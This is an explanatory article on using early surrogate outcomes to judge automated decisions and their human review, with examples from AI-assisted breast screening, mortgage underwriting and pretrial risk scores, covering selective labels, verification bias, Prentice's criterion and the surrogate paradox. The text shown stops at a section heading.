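# Early surrogate outcomes for judging automated decisions

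## Why do verdicts on automated decisions take years, and what can be seen sooner?

Hospitals, lenders and courts use software to make decisions about people, or to propose decisions that a person then confirms. Whether such a decision was right often depends on what happens much later, such as whether the patient dies of cancer, the borrower repays the loan, or the released defendant commits a new crime. This later event, which the decision is meant to influence, is called the final outcome. Because it takes so long to observe, evaluators instead use an earlier measurement, called a surrogate outcome or surrogate, such as a biopsy result, a missed payment, or a missed appointment with a probation officer. Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades because a trial that tracks blood pressure can finish long before one that counts strokes.

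Two radiologists at a German screening unit read a 69-year-old woman's mammogram and flagged nothing. Transpara, a commercial AI program, gave the same images a 10, the top of its risk scale, but the radiologists hadn't seen that score. The score alone sent her case to a consensus meeting, and further tests, including a biopsy, found an invasive breast cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) counts hers among ten cancers that only the software picked up. The biopsy confirmed the cancer, but screening exists to prevent deaths, and nobody will ever know whether this finding prevented hers. Once doctors treat a tumour, they can't find out what it would have done untreated, and some tumours would never have caused symptoms or death. Doctors call the detection of such a tumour overdiagnosis.

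Suppose an automated underwriting system approves a thirty-year mortgage, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US agency, insures the lender against default. Signs of trouble can appear within months. *Early Default Intervention* (2016), a part of the agency's handbook for lenders, defines an early payment default as a loan that falls 60 days behind within the first six payments. Each month, lenders must select every such loan for a quality review, according to FHA (2025). Six on-time payments are much weaker evidence about the approval than six missed ones, because the borrower could still default in the ninth year and cause a loss. Strictly speaking, we can't know the approval was right until the borrower has paid off the debt.

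The third case is a randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person may leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must post cash bail. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Suppose the formula recommends a signature bond and the man goes home. He could miss his first court date within weeks. He could also commit a crime on any day until his case closes, so the decision can't be judged a success before then.

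| Field and decision | Surrogate and its delay | Intermediate outcome and its delay | Final outcome and its delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: recall or clear a woman after a mammogram | Biopsy result, days to weeks after recall; tumour size and stage, weeks to months | Interval cancer, up to about 2 years | Death from breast cancer, about 10 years or more |
| Lending: approve or refuse a mortgage | Early payment default, roughly the first half-year | Serious delinquency later on, about 1 to 3 years | Full repayment or loss, up to 30 years |
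| Release: free a person or hold them | Missed court date or technical violation, days to months | New arrest or revocation, months to about 2 years | New crime, months before a trial and often several years under parole |

An intermediate outcome arrives after the first surrogate but before the final outcome. A technical violation is a breach of a supervision rule, such as a missed appointment, that is not itself a crime. Revocation ends supervision and sends the person to jail or prison. The loan delays depend on the contract, and the release delays depend on how quickly courts resolve cases and how long supervision lasts, so both are rough typical ranges.

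In *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer*, Lee, Boscardin and colleagues (2013) measured the screening delay by pooling five randomised trials of mammography against usual care. On average, it took 10.7 years for screening to prevent one breast cancer death per 1,000 women screened (confidence interval 4.4 to 21.6 years), and 3.0 years to prevent one per 5,000. The trials offered between two and eight rounds of screening, so the benefit of a single reading should take longer to show. *The number of women who would need to be screened regularly* puts some of the last deaths two to three decades after screening.

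Enrolling more participants can shorten a trial somewhat. In a simulated trial in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, 6,000 women per arm needed 21 years of follow-up to show a significant difference in breast cancer deaths, while far larger arms could show one after three years. That trial compared screening with no screening. A trial of AI-supported reading compares two ways of reading the same kind of image, so the difference in deaths is presumably smaller and the trial would need even more women or more years.

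This is why researchers are interested in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Even these results take years. The Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported screening began enrolling women in April 2021, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its interval cancer result in January 2026.

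### Human review and its four cases

In many settings, automated decisions go through human review, in which a person checks the decision and can uphold or overturn it. The German consensus meeting did this for the score of 10, and a judge does it for a bail recommendation, if we treat the recommendation as the decision that would otherwise take effect. Since the automated decision can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can uphold or overturn it, there are four cases.

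| | Review upholds the decision | Review overturns the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right** | Correct decision stands | Error introduced |
| **Algorithm wrong** | Error stands | Error prevented |

Review prevents an error when it overturns a wrong automated decision that would otherwise have taken effect, and introduces an error when it overturns a correct one. If review prevents P errors, introduces I, and leaves S uncorrected, the total is S + I with review and would be S + P without it. Review therefore reduces the number of errors by P − I. This doesn't depend on S, so an evaluator needs only the outcomes of the overturned cases to measure what review achieved.

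The number of overrides does not indicate the value of P − I. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that people override recommendations often and with mixed results. In one sample of 62 judges, the weaker performers were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a poor predictor of pretrial misconduct. The stronger performers seemed to pick out useful facts that the algorithm did not have. The survey also describes experiments by Green and Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm itself, so their departures from the recommendation did more harm than good. These experimental results may not apply to a judge who has the defendant in the room.

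### Blocked decisions hide their outcomes

Some of the outcomes needed to count P and I never become available, however long one waits. An applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it, and a person in jail cannot reoffend outside. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty, which arises because the human decisions being evaluated also determine which cases have an outcome.

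*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the observed outcome as Y = D × T. T is 1 if a person would default on a loan, or would commit misconduct on release, and 0 if not. D is 1 if the person actually gets the loan or the release, and 0 if not. When D is 0, Y is 0 whatever T is, so a careless analyst will count every refusal and every detention as a success. In lending, the applicant must also accept the terms before any default can occur. As a result, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, a benchmark on a bank's existing data measures a model's error among the people the bank accepted, which may differ considerably from its error among everyone who applied.

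The missing outcomes can be estimated by assuming that a detained defendant would have behaved like a released one with the same record, but this works only if the record contains everything relevant that the judge knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives single estimates when outcomes are missing as if at random among cases with the same recorded facts. When the decision maker saw more than the record shows, it gives only ranges. This is a drawback because the most valuable reviewers are those who notice things the software missed.

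In Dane County, the judge decided 948 cases with the recommendation in hand and went against it in 232. In 162 of these, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the defendant's later conduct usually shows whether the override prevented an error or introduced one. In the other 70, the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash bail, so we don't know how the defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. Some will have paid and gone home, but having money at stake may have changed their behavior. (*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this effect of a decision on the outcome as a separate problem from missing outcomes.) Each of the 70 belongs to P or to I. If the other 162 overrides prevented n more errors than they introduced, the net figure for all 232 is between n − 70 and n + 70.

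Ben-Michael and colleagues got further on a related question, whether seeing the recommendation improves the judge's decisions, because chance determined which hearings received it. A judge can err by releasing someone when the release ends badly, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind of error is visible. The number of errors of the second kind is the number of people who would have behaved well without bail, minus the number the judge released who did behave well. Nobody knows how many people would have behaved well, but random assignment makes their expected share the same with and without the recommendation, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. The researchers could only bound the comparison between the judge and the formula on its own, but the bounds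 were tight enough to show that the formula did significantly worse on missed court dates and new violent crime. At least on those two measures, overrides in that courtroom prevented more errors than they introduced.

Screening reverses the pattern, because recalling a woman leads to further tests and, where needed, a biopsy, which show whether she has cancer, while not recalling her leaves the answer unknown. At the German unit 1,223 mammograms received the top score, and the consensus meeting recalled 424 of those women, of whom 102 had cancer. The other 799 had no further work-up, and Lehnen and colleagues counted them as negative. A cancer among them can still surface later, whereas a refused loan can never default. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, examined 120 interval cancers whose earlier mammograms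 had the top AI score, and in 93 the software's mark matched the site of the tumour. Not all 93 were clearly reading errors, since in 37 of them reviewers who knew where the cancer had appeared still classified the earlier images as negative.

### The price of waiting and the price of acting early

While an evaluator waits for the final outcome, the system stays in use, and if it is faulty, it keeps producing the same errors. Adoption can also spread before the evidence is available. Many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI in breast cancer screening when Lund University announced the two-year MASAI results in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

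Waiting can also produce a verdict on software that clinics have since replaced. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the interval cancer result came out. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Radiologists had found a four-millimetre tumour in one 53-year-old woman at screening. Version 1.7 scored her images 5, in the low-risk band, and version 2.1 scored them 10. A finding about how version 1.7 treats such a case therefore does not apply to version 2.1.

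Acting early avoids these problems but risks a wrong verdict, because a surrogate is useful only to the extent that changes in it are reflected in the final outcome. For example, in the same Norwegian data, the share of 737 screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the new version. Judged by that figure alone, the update would look like a clear improvement. But among 200 interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, because 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it.

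Early loan defaults can also mislead because some result from events that no underwriting system could have known about. If a borrower stops paying because a hurricane wrecked the house, the default isn't evidence that the approval was a mistake. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, FHA (2024) waived its review requirement for certain loans in the disaster areas that had closed before the storms and became early payment defaults between November 2024 and April 2025.

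## When can an early outcome stand in for a late one?

Evaluators usually choose a surrogate because it correlates with the final outcome, but even a surrogate that predicts the outcome well can mislead them about which of two ways of making decisions works better. For example, tumour size seems a reasonable early measure of a breast screening programme because women with large tumours die of the disease more often than women with small ones. This correlation only shows which women are at greater risk, while an evaluator needs to know which programme leads to fewer deaths.

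Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition under which a measurement is a surrogate only if a test for a difference between treatments on that measurement is also a valid test for a difference on the final outcome. Prentice had drugs and screening programmes in mind. For automated decisions, the treatment is a decision policy, such as letting an algorithm's decisions take effect directly or having a person review them first.

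### Prentice's criterion

Let X be the policy, with X = 1 for the algorithm alone and X = 2 for the algorithm with human review. S is the surrogate, and T is the final outcome, which is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, wrote Prentice's criterion for this yes-or-no case as

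P(T = 1 | S, X) = P(T = 1 | S)

In words, once we know a case's surrogate result, learning which policy handled the case tells us nothing more about how it will end. (Prentice's original version uses the death rate at each moment in place of a single probability, and the whole history of the surrogate up to that moment in place of S.)

To see why this is useful, split the final outcome by surrogate value:

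P(T = 1 | X) = Σₛ P(T = 1 | S = s, X) × P(S = s | X)

If the criterion holds, the first factor on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The policy can then affect the final outcome only by changing how many cases have each surrogate value. So two policies that produce the same distribution of surrogate values also produce the same rate of bad final outcomes.

When the surrogate is also a yes-or-no result, the criterion gives the size of the effect on the final outcome too. Suppose that under either policy, 30% of cases with a bad surrogate result end badly, and 5% of the others do. If human review lowers the share of bad surrogate results from 20% to 12%, the share of bad final outcomes must fall from 10% to 8%.

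Two more conditions must hold before we can infer a change in the final outcome from a change in the surrogate. The surrogate must be related to the final outcome, and the changes must not cancel out. If the surrogate takes several values, a policy could move some cases to a better value and others to a worse one, leaving the average risk unchanged. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that the criterion is equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no outcomes and is not straightforward to verify.

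Prentice used an example from breast screening, where his colleagues were studying whether a diagnosis of advanced cancer could stand in for death from breast cancer. "Advanced" might mean a tumour of at least two centimetres that has reached the lymph nodes. The criterion then requires that women without such a diagnosis die of breast cancer at the same rate whichever screening programme they were in. That is plausible only if the definition is broad enough to exclude only cancers that rarely kill. The criterion also requires that women with the diagnosis die at the same rate whichever programme they were in. This calls for a narrow definition, because screening could otherwise shift women towards the milder end of the advanced group and save lives without changing the number of advanced diagnoses. Researchers therefore have to find a cut-off that comes close to meeting both requirements.

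*On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* disputes the criterion itself. It responds to other statisticians who assumed that the criterion held in breast cancer trials and calculated that predictors of death would give nearly three times as much statistical information about the treatment's effect on deaths as observing the deaths would. The paper accepts the arithmetic but calls the strategy flawed. I think the predictors appear more informative than the deaths because the calculation assumes the criterion holds. If the predictors captured everything the treatment does, the actual deaths would add only chance variation, but if they miss something, the estimate is wrong despite its precision.

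### How a surrogate fails

The criterion holds if the full causal diagram contains only the policy, the surrogate and the final outcome, with one arrow from the policy to the surrogate and another from the surrogate to the final outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) discusses two additions to this diagram that make the criterion fail.

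One possible addition to the causal diagram is an arrow directly from the policy to the final outcome, bypassing the surrogate. Prentice's example is a cancer drug with life-threatening side effects, which the surrogate, tumour shrinkage, doesn't measure. Human review could also create a bypass. Suppose a panel takes several weeks to check each recall that an AI program proposes after a mammogram. Biopsies might confirm the same cancers as they would without the panel, but the women would start treatment later, and some might die as a result.

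The other addition is a fourth box for a hidden cause, with arrows to both the surrogate and the final outcome. Suppose an algorithm approves 1,000 loans, and the surrogate is a missed first payment. Of the 100 borrowers who miss it, 60 are short of money, and 30 of their loans end in a loss. The other 40 forgot to pay, and all of them eventually repay their loans. Then add a reviewer who upholds every approval but phones each borrower to explain how to pay. The 40 forgetful borrowers now pay on time, and the same 30 loans end in a loss. The loss rate among borrowers who miss the first payment rises from 30% to 50%, although the calls did not change anyone's ability to repay. The criterion fails because borrowers with the same surrogate result differ between the two policies.

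Assigning the policy at random does not solve this. It makes the two groups of 1,000 borrowers alike, but the borrowers who missed a payment in one group can still differ from those who missed one in the other. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) point out in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* that the estimated direction of an effect can be wrong even when treatment is random and all of its effect runs through the surrogate. They add that combining many early measurements into a surrogate index makes it less likely that part of the effect bypasses the surrogate, but that a hidden cause can still distort the forecast.

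### Predicting cases and predicting effects

Individual-level association is how well the surrogate predicts the final outcome in individual cases. It is strong in the loan example. If 45 of the 900 borrowers who made their first payment also go on to cause a loss, the loss rate without the phone call is 5% for them and 30% for those who missed the payment. A lender would be right to closely watch the borrowers who missed it.

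Trial-level association is how well an intervention's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome across many trials. A trial of the phone call would find 40 fewer missed payments but no fewer losses. We could use the individual-level association to identify borrowers in trouble, but not to determine whether preventing a missed payment would get any of them out of trouble.

*Relation between tumour response to first-line chemotherapy and survival* (Buyse, Thirion and colleagues, 2000) pooled 25 randomised trials with 3,791 patients who had advanced colorectal cancer. Tumours responded in 22% of patients on the experimental regimens and 12% of those on the standard one, and survival also improved slightly. But a treatment that halved the odds of a tumour not responding would be expected to lower the odds of death by only 6%. Differences between trials in how much treatment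 improved tumour response explained less than half of the variation in how much it improved survival.

Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) point out in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* that patients whose tumours responded lived significantly longer. Some of these patients may have had milder disease or been fitter to start with, and a drug that shrinks a sicker patient's tumour doesn't give that patient the same outlook.

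The usual summary of trial-level association is the trial-level R squared. Each trial is a point on a graph, with its effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the final outcome on the vertical axis. R squared is the share of the variation in effects on the final outcome that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. It is 1 if every trial lies on the line and 0 if the line accounts for none of the variation. For tumour response, it was below one half.

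The 2008 analysis tested a different surrogate, the time until the cancer returns or progresses or the patient dies. In ten trials of early colorectal cancer, with 10,255 patients, the surrogate's correlation with survival was 0.96 at the individual level and 0.94 at the trial level, which makes the trial-level R squared about 0.88. Deaths count as events in both measures, so some agreement is guaranteed. In ten trials of advanced disease, the individual-level correlation was 0.82 and the trial-level correlation was 0.99. The trial-level result depended heavily on one 150-patient trial that found unusually large benefits. Without that trial, the correlation fell to 0.74, and R squared fell from about 0.98 to 0.55.

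The slope of the line shows how large a gain in the final outcome to expect from a gain on the surrogate, and it can be below one even when R squared is high. For the trials in advanced disease, the ordinary estimate of the slope was 0.81, but a method less sensitive to outliers gave 0.45. Buyse and colleagues therefore also calculated the smallest surrogate benefit that would predict any survival benefit in a new trial. This was a 14% reduction in the risk of progression, or 23% if the trial of 150 patients is left out. A review policy that improves a surrogate by two or three per cent might fall well below the equivalent threshold, whatever that is.

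Calculating such a threshold requires several trials with different effects, each followed until the final outcome is known. The Swedish screening trial and the Dane County bail trial would each contribute one point, on separate plots.

### The proportion of effect explained

An evaluator with a single trial can instead estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect explained by the surrogate. Freedman and colleagues estimate the effect on the final outcome twice, once without adjustment and once adjusted to compare cases with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of the adjusted effect to the unadjusted one. If Prentice's criterion holds, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion is 1.

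They applied it to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The drug's effect was −0.261 on the logistic scale, which statisticians use for such comparisons. Adjusting for each man's cholesterol after one year shrank the effect to −0.131, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so the data showed little more than that cholesterol explained at least some of the benefit.

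This imprecision is typical. The drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. In such a study, even if the surrogate truly explains the whole effect, the chance of demonstrating that it explains more than half is 39%. With an effect four times its standard error, that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of demonstrating that the surrogate explains more than three quarters is still only 25%. So showing that a surrogate could have replaced the final outcome requires a large and clear effect on that outcome. Finding no significant departure from the criterion is also weak evidence that the criterion holds, since a small study will often miss a departure.

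The proportion is also a problem when the policy has little or no overall effect. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that it is undefined when the total effect is zero, because one can't divide by zero. This could easily happen with human review, which may prevent about as many errors as it introduces. The adjustment also doesn't remove hidden causes. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing cases that happen to have the same surrogate value is not equivalent to fixing that value by experiment.

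### The surrogate paradox

In the loan example, the surrogate improved and the final outcome stayed the same, but the final outcome can also get worse. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the final outcome, yet the treatment worsens the final outcome.

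In an invented example, a new review rule applies to 1,000 cases. In 200 cases, it turns a bad surrogate result into a good one without changing the final outcome. In another 100, it turns a good surrogate result into a bad one, and 50 of these cases end badly when they would have ended well. Nothing changes in the remaining 700. The rule produces 100 more good surrogate results but 50 fewer good final outcomes.

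To complete the example, suppose that 120 of the 200 improved cases end well under either rule. Of the 100 worsened cases, 90 end well under the old rule and 40 under the new one. With suitable numbers for the other 700, we get this:

| | Good surrogate result | Bad surrogate result | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old rule** | 450 of 500 end well (90%) | 200 of 500 end well (40%) | 650 of 1,000 end well |
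| **New rule** | 480 of 600 end well (80%) | 120 of 400 end well (30%) | 600 of 1,000 end well |

Under both rules, cases with a good surrogate result are 50 percentage points more likely to end well than cases without one. An evaluator who knew the old rule's percentages and saw the new rule's surrogate results would expect 90% of the 600 cases with a good result and 40% of the other 400 to end well. That makes 700 cases, 50 more than under the old rule, when in fact 50 fewer end well.

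The forecast fails because the new rule improves the surrogate in cases where that doesn't affect the late outcome and worsens it in cases where it does. Bibaut and colleagues describe the same pattern for a streaming service. A change could greatly increase viewing among subscribers unlikely to cancel and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling, so that total viewing and cancellations both rise.

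The proportion of effect explained behaves strangely here. Among cases with the same surrogate result, the new rule lowers the share that end well by 10 points, while the overall drop is 5 points. If we apply Freedman's formula to these percentages, the proportion is 1 − 10/5, or −1, which isn't a proportion of anything. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* uses a different definition, which looks at cases whose surrogate result would be the same under both treatments. In the example these are the 700 cases where nothing changes, so no effect remains and the proportion is 1. A surrogate that pointed in the wrong direction would get a perfect score. (An evaluator couldn't calculate this directly, since each case goes through only one of the two rules.)

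If a yes-or-no surrogate meets Prentice's criterion, the paradox can't occur. The surrogate in the table fails the criterion, since 90% became 80% and 40% became 30%, but nobody can see that until the final outcomes under the new rule arrive. For a surrogate measured on a scale, meeting the criterion doesn't exclude the paradox. Suppose a woman's risk of dying depends only on the size of her tumour at detection. A policy that finds a hundred tumours at 5 millimetres instead of 8, and five at 40 millimetres instead of 15, lowers the average size but could still increase deaths. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, the standard tests of a surrogate also don't fully exclude the paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that do exclude it and that analysts can test on observed data.

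### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known real case comes from cardiology. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the late 1980s doctors knew that these beats were a risk factor for sudden death, but not whether drug treatment reduced the risk (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The trial behind that report, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, set out to test this with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

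Before random assignment, patients took a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. Only patients whose extra beats it suppressed were then assigned to the drug or a placebo. The researchers therefore knew that the drug improved the surrogate outcome in the people they were studying.

The trial stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that in the interim results even deaths from arrhythmia, which the treatment should have prevented, were 3.6 times as common on the drugs as on placebo.

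The extra beats were a warning sign, so the individual-level association was real. The drugs presumably did harm in a way that did not show up in the count of extra beats, although the investigators could not say how. Without a placebo group and a count of deaths, a doctor would have seen only that a patient's heartbeat had become more regular.

### Valid for which decisions, and for whom?

Prentice defines a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared, so a surrogate can be valid for one comparison and not for another. His example is blood pressure, which may serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not when comparing cholesterol-lowering ones. Similarly, a missed first payment might be a good surrogate for comparing two methods of checking an applicant's income, but it would be a poor one for judging the phone call.

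Even within one disease, how well an early outcome stands in for a late one can depend on the type of treatment. The time until progression tracked survival well in the ten trials of chemotherapy for advanced colorectal cancer. In two earlier trials of interferon-α, a different kind of drug, Buyse and colleagues had found that the effects on the two outcomes correlated very poorly across sites. Interferon had no overall effect on either outcome, though, so there may have been little effect to correlate. Buyse and colleagues still recommended rechecking their results for the antibody drugs then coming into use.

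Prentice did allow a surrogate to be extended to some other comparisons. If researchers established advanced breast cancer as a surrogate by comparing standard mammography with no screening, it might also serve for comparing other mammography programmes. It is hard to say in advance whether AI-supported reading is similar enough to count. The software might find a different mix of tumours, including more that would never have caused harm, and a drop in advanced cancers would then not predict deaths in the same way. Meta-analyses of cancer stage can help only as far as the programmes they cover resemble the new one.

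The population matters for a similar reason. A missed first payment may usually be due to forgetfulness among borrowers with ample savings, but to financial trouble among borrowers with none. A person's history can also matter. Prentice cites the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. He suggests that lowering a risk factor may take a long time to reduce a person's risk of death and may never fully undo the effects of the years before. A man who has just lowered his cholesterol may not have the same risk as one whose cholesterol was always low. So if a lender validates a surrogate on its existing customers and then uses an algorithm to approve people it used to refuse, it needs to check the surrogate again on the new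 borrowers.

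## What does a biopsy result say about an AI flag and the reader who reviewed it?

In breast screening, a biopsy result is an unusually quick surrogate outcome. Within weeks of a suspicious mammogram, a doctor can take a tissue sample with a needle and a pathologist can examine it. If the sample contains cancer, the AI program that flagged the images seems to have been right. But most flagged women never have a biopsy, because the people who review the flags first decide against one.

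### From an AI score to a pathology report

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could choose for each woman whether to use a viewer with an AI program called Vara MG. A radiologist using the viewer first read the images without help. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious but the program rated the images as highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

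If either radiologist considers the case suspicious, it goes to a consensus conference, where both radiologists and a head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman. Recalled women have further tests, such as ultrasound, magnified mammogram views or an MRI scan. Only about a quarter of the recalled women in the study had a biopsy.

People can overturn the program's flag at three points. The reader can reject the alert, the conference can decide against a recall, and the doctors who do further tests can decide that no biopsy is needed. The pathologist comes after all of them and supplies the surrogate outcome.

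| Stage | Examinations | Confirmed cancers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw an alert | 2,233 | 9 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 19 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 | 38 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 | 100 |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and another 536 that they accepted did not lead to a recall. (The other radiologist could still have sent some of the rejected cases to the conference.)

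### Positive predictive value per flag, recall and biopsy

The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 9% per alert and 38% per recall in the table. Eisemann and colleagues don't give a figure per biopsy for the alerts alone, but they estimate that 64.5% of biopsies found cancer across all women in the AI group.

The value per flag is the number of confirmed cancers a screening programme finds for each flag its staff must review. It depends on the reviewers as well as the software, since a cancer that the reviewers dismiss counts as a false alarm. The value per recall is the share of recalled women who are confirmed to have cancer, which is what a woman wants to know when she is called back. The value per biopsy shows how well the further tests pick out the women who need a biopsy. It shows little about the software, because people have already removed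 most of the poor flags by that stage.

None of these figures shows whether the reviewers dismissed the right women. Suppose two panels review the same 1,000 flags. One recalls 400 women and finds 80 cancers, while the other recalls 150 and finds 60. The stricter panel's predictive value per recall is 40%, compared with 20% for the other panel, but it sent home 20 women whose cancers the other panel found.

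After adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues put the predictive value per recall at 17.9% for women screened with AI support and 14.9% for those screened without it. Before adjustment, the figures were 14.5% with AI and 15.6% without. Some adjustment was necessary because radiologists tended to use the AI viewer for easier cases, which contain fewer cancers. But AI's apparent advantage on this measure depends entirely on the adjustment being right.

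### Verification bias

The panel recalled 400 of 1,000 flagged women, and biopsies confirmed cancer in 80 of those recalled. The other 600 women never had a biopsy. If 2% of them have cancer, review introduced 12 errors, but if 0.5% do, it introduced 3. The biopsy results are the same either way, so an evaluator can't tell from them which is true.

Verification bias is the distortion caused by giving the confirming test to only some cases, usually the suspicious ones. As in the selective labels problem, the people under evaluation decide who receives it. Lehnen and colleagues used a common shortcut and counted the dismissed women as cancer-free, which assumes that the panel introduced no errors.

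| | 2% of dismissed women have cancer | 0.5% of dismissed women have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented | 588 | 597 |
| Errors introduced | 12 | 3 |
| Net errors prevented | 576 | 594 |
| Flagged cancers that the panel recalled | 80 of 92 (87%) | 80 of 83 (96%) |
| Net benefit if one missed cancer counts as 50 false recalls | −12 | 447 |

Verification bias barely changes the net number of errors prevented, but that number gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall equal weight, which few patients would accept. If one missed cancer is as bad as 50 unnecessary recalls, the panel did slightly more harm than good at 2% and a lot of good at 0.5%. The weight of 50 is invented, but with any large weight, the result depends on the women nobody tested.

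A programme could recall a random sample of the dismissed women for further imaging, but the sample would have to be large. Among 100 of them, we'd expect two cancers at the higher rate and one or none at the lower rate, so a sample with the lower rate could easily contain more cancers by chance.

### The ScreenTrustCAD trial

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial shows how differently a panel can treat flags from software and flags from colleagues. Two radiologists and an AI program independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus panel reviewed every case that at least one of them flagged. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the 5,489 flagged cases by who had flagged them.

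| Flagged by | Flags | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 283 |

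The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. But among the women it recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI. One of these women, a 55-year-old whom neither radiologist had flagged, had a nine-millimetre invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' conclusion that radiologists may rely less on the software than on each other, which could reduce the benefit of AI in screening. The 22% cancer rate is an average over 86 women whom the panel picked out of 1,886, presumably because their images looked worst. The next 100 women might have had a far lower rate, or almost no cancer, so the 22% doesn't show that the panel should have recalled many more of the women flagged only by AI. The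 researchers acknowledge that the panel may have recalled fewer of these women because their images had less obvious signs, not because it distrusted the software.

The results are much more informative about false alarms. The panel recalled 263 women whom one radiologist alone had flagged, and 254 of them did not have cancer. Among the recalled women whom both radiologists but not the AI had flagged, 351 of 360 did not have cancer. All these women had further tests, so verification bias affects these figures much less. The panel was probably too willing to recall women on a colleague's suspicion when the AI had not flagged them. To find out whether it was also too reluctant to act on the AI's flags, the researchers plan to count interval cancers among the 1,800 women it dismissed.

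A different screening service got a similar yield from its AI flags. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes the use of AI as an additional reader after ordinary double reading. Staff gave 2,606 flagged cases an extra review, which led to 70 extra recalls and found 24 extra cancers, or about 9 cancers per 1,000 flags and 34 per 100 extra recalls.

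### Following the women whose flags reviewers dismissed

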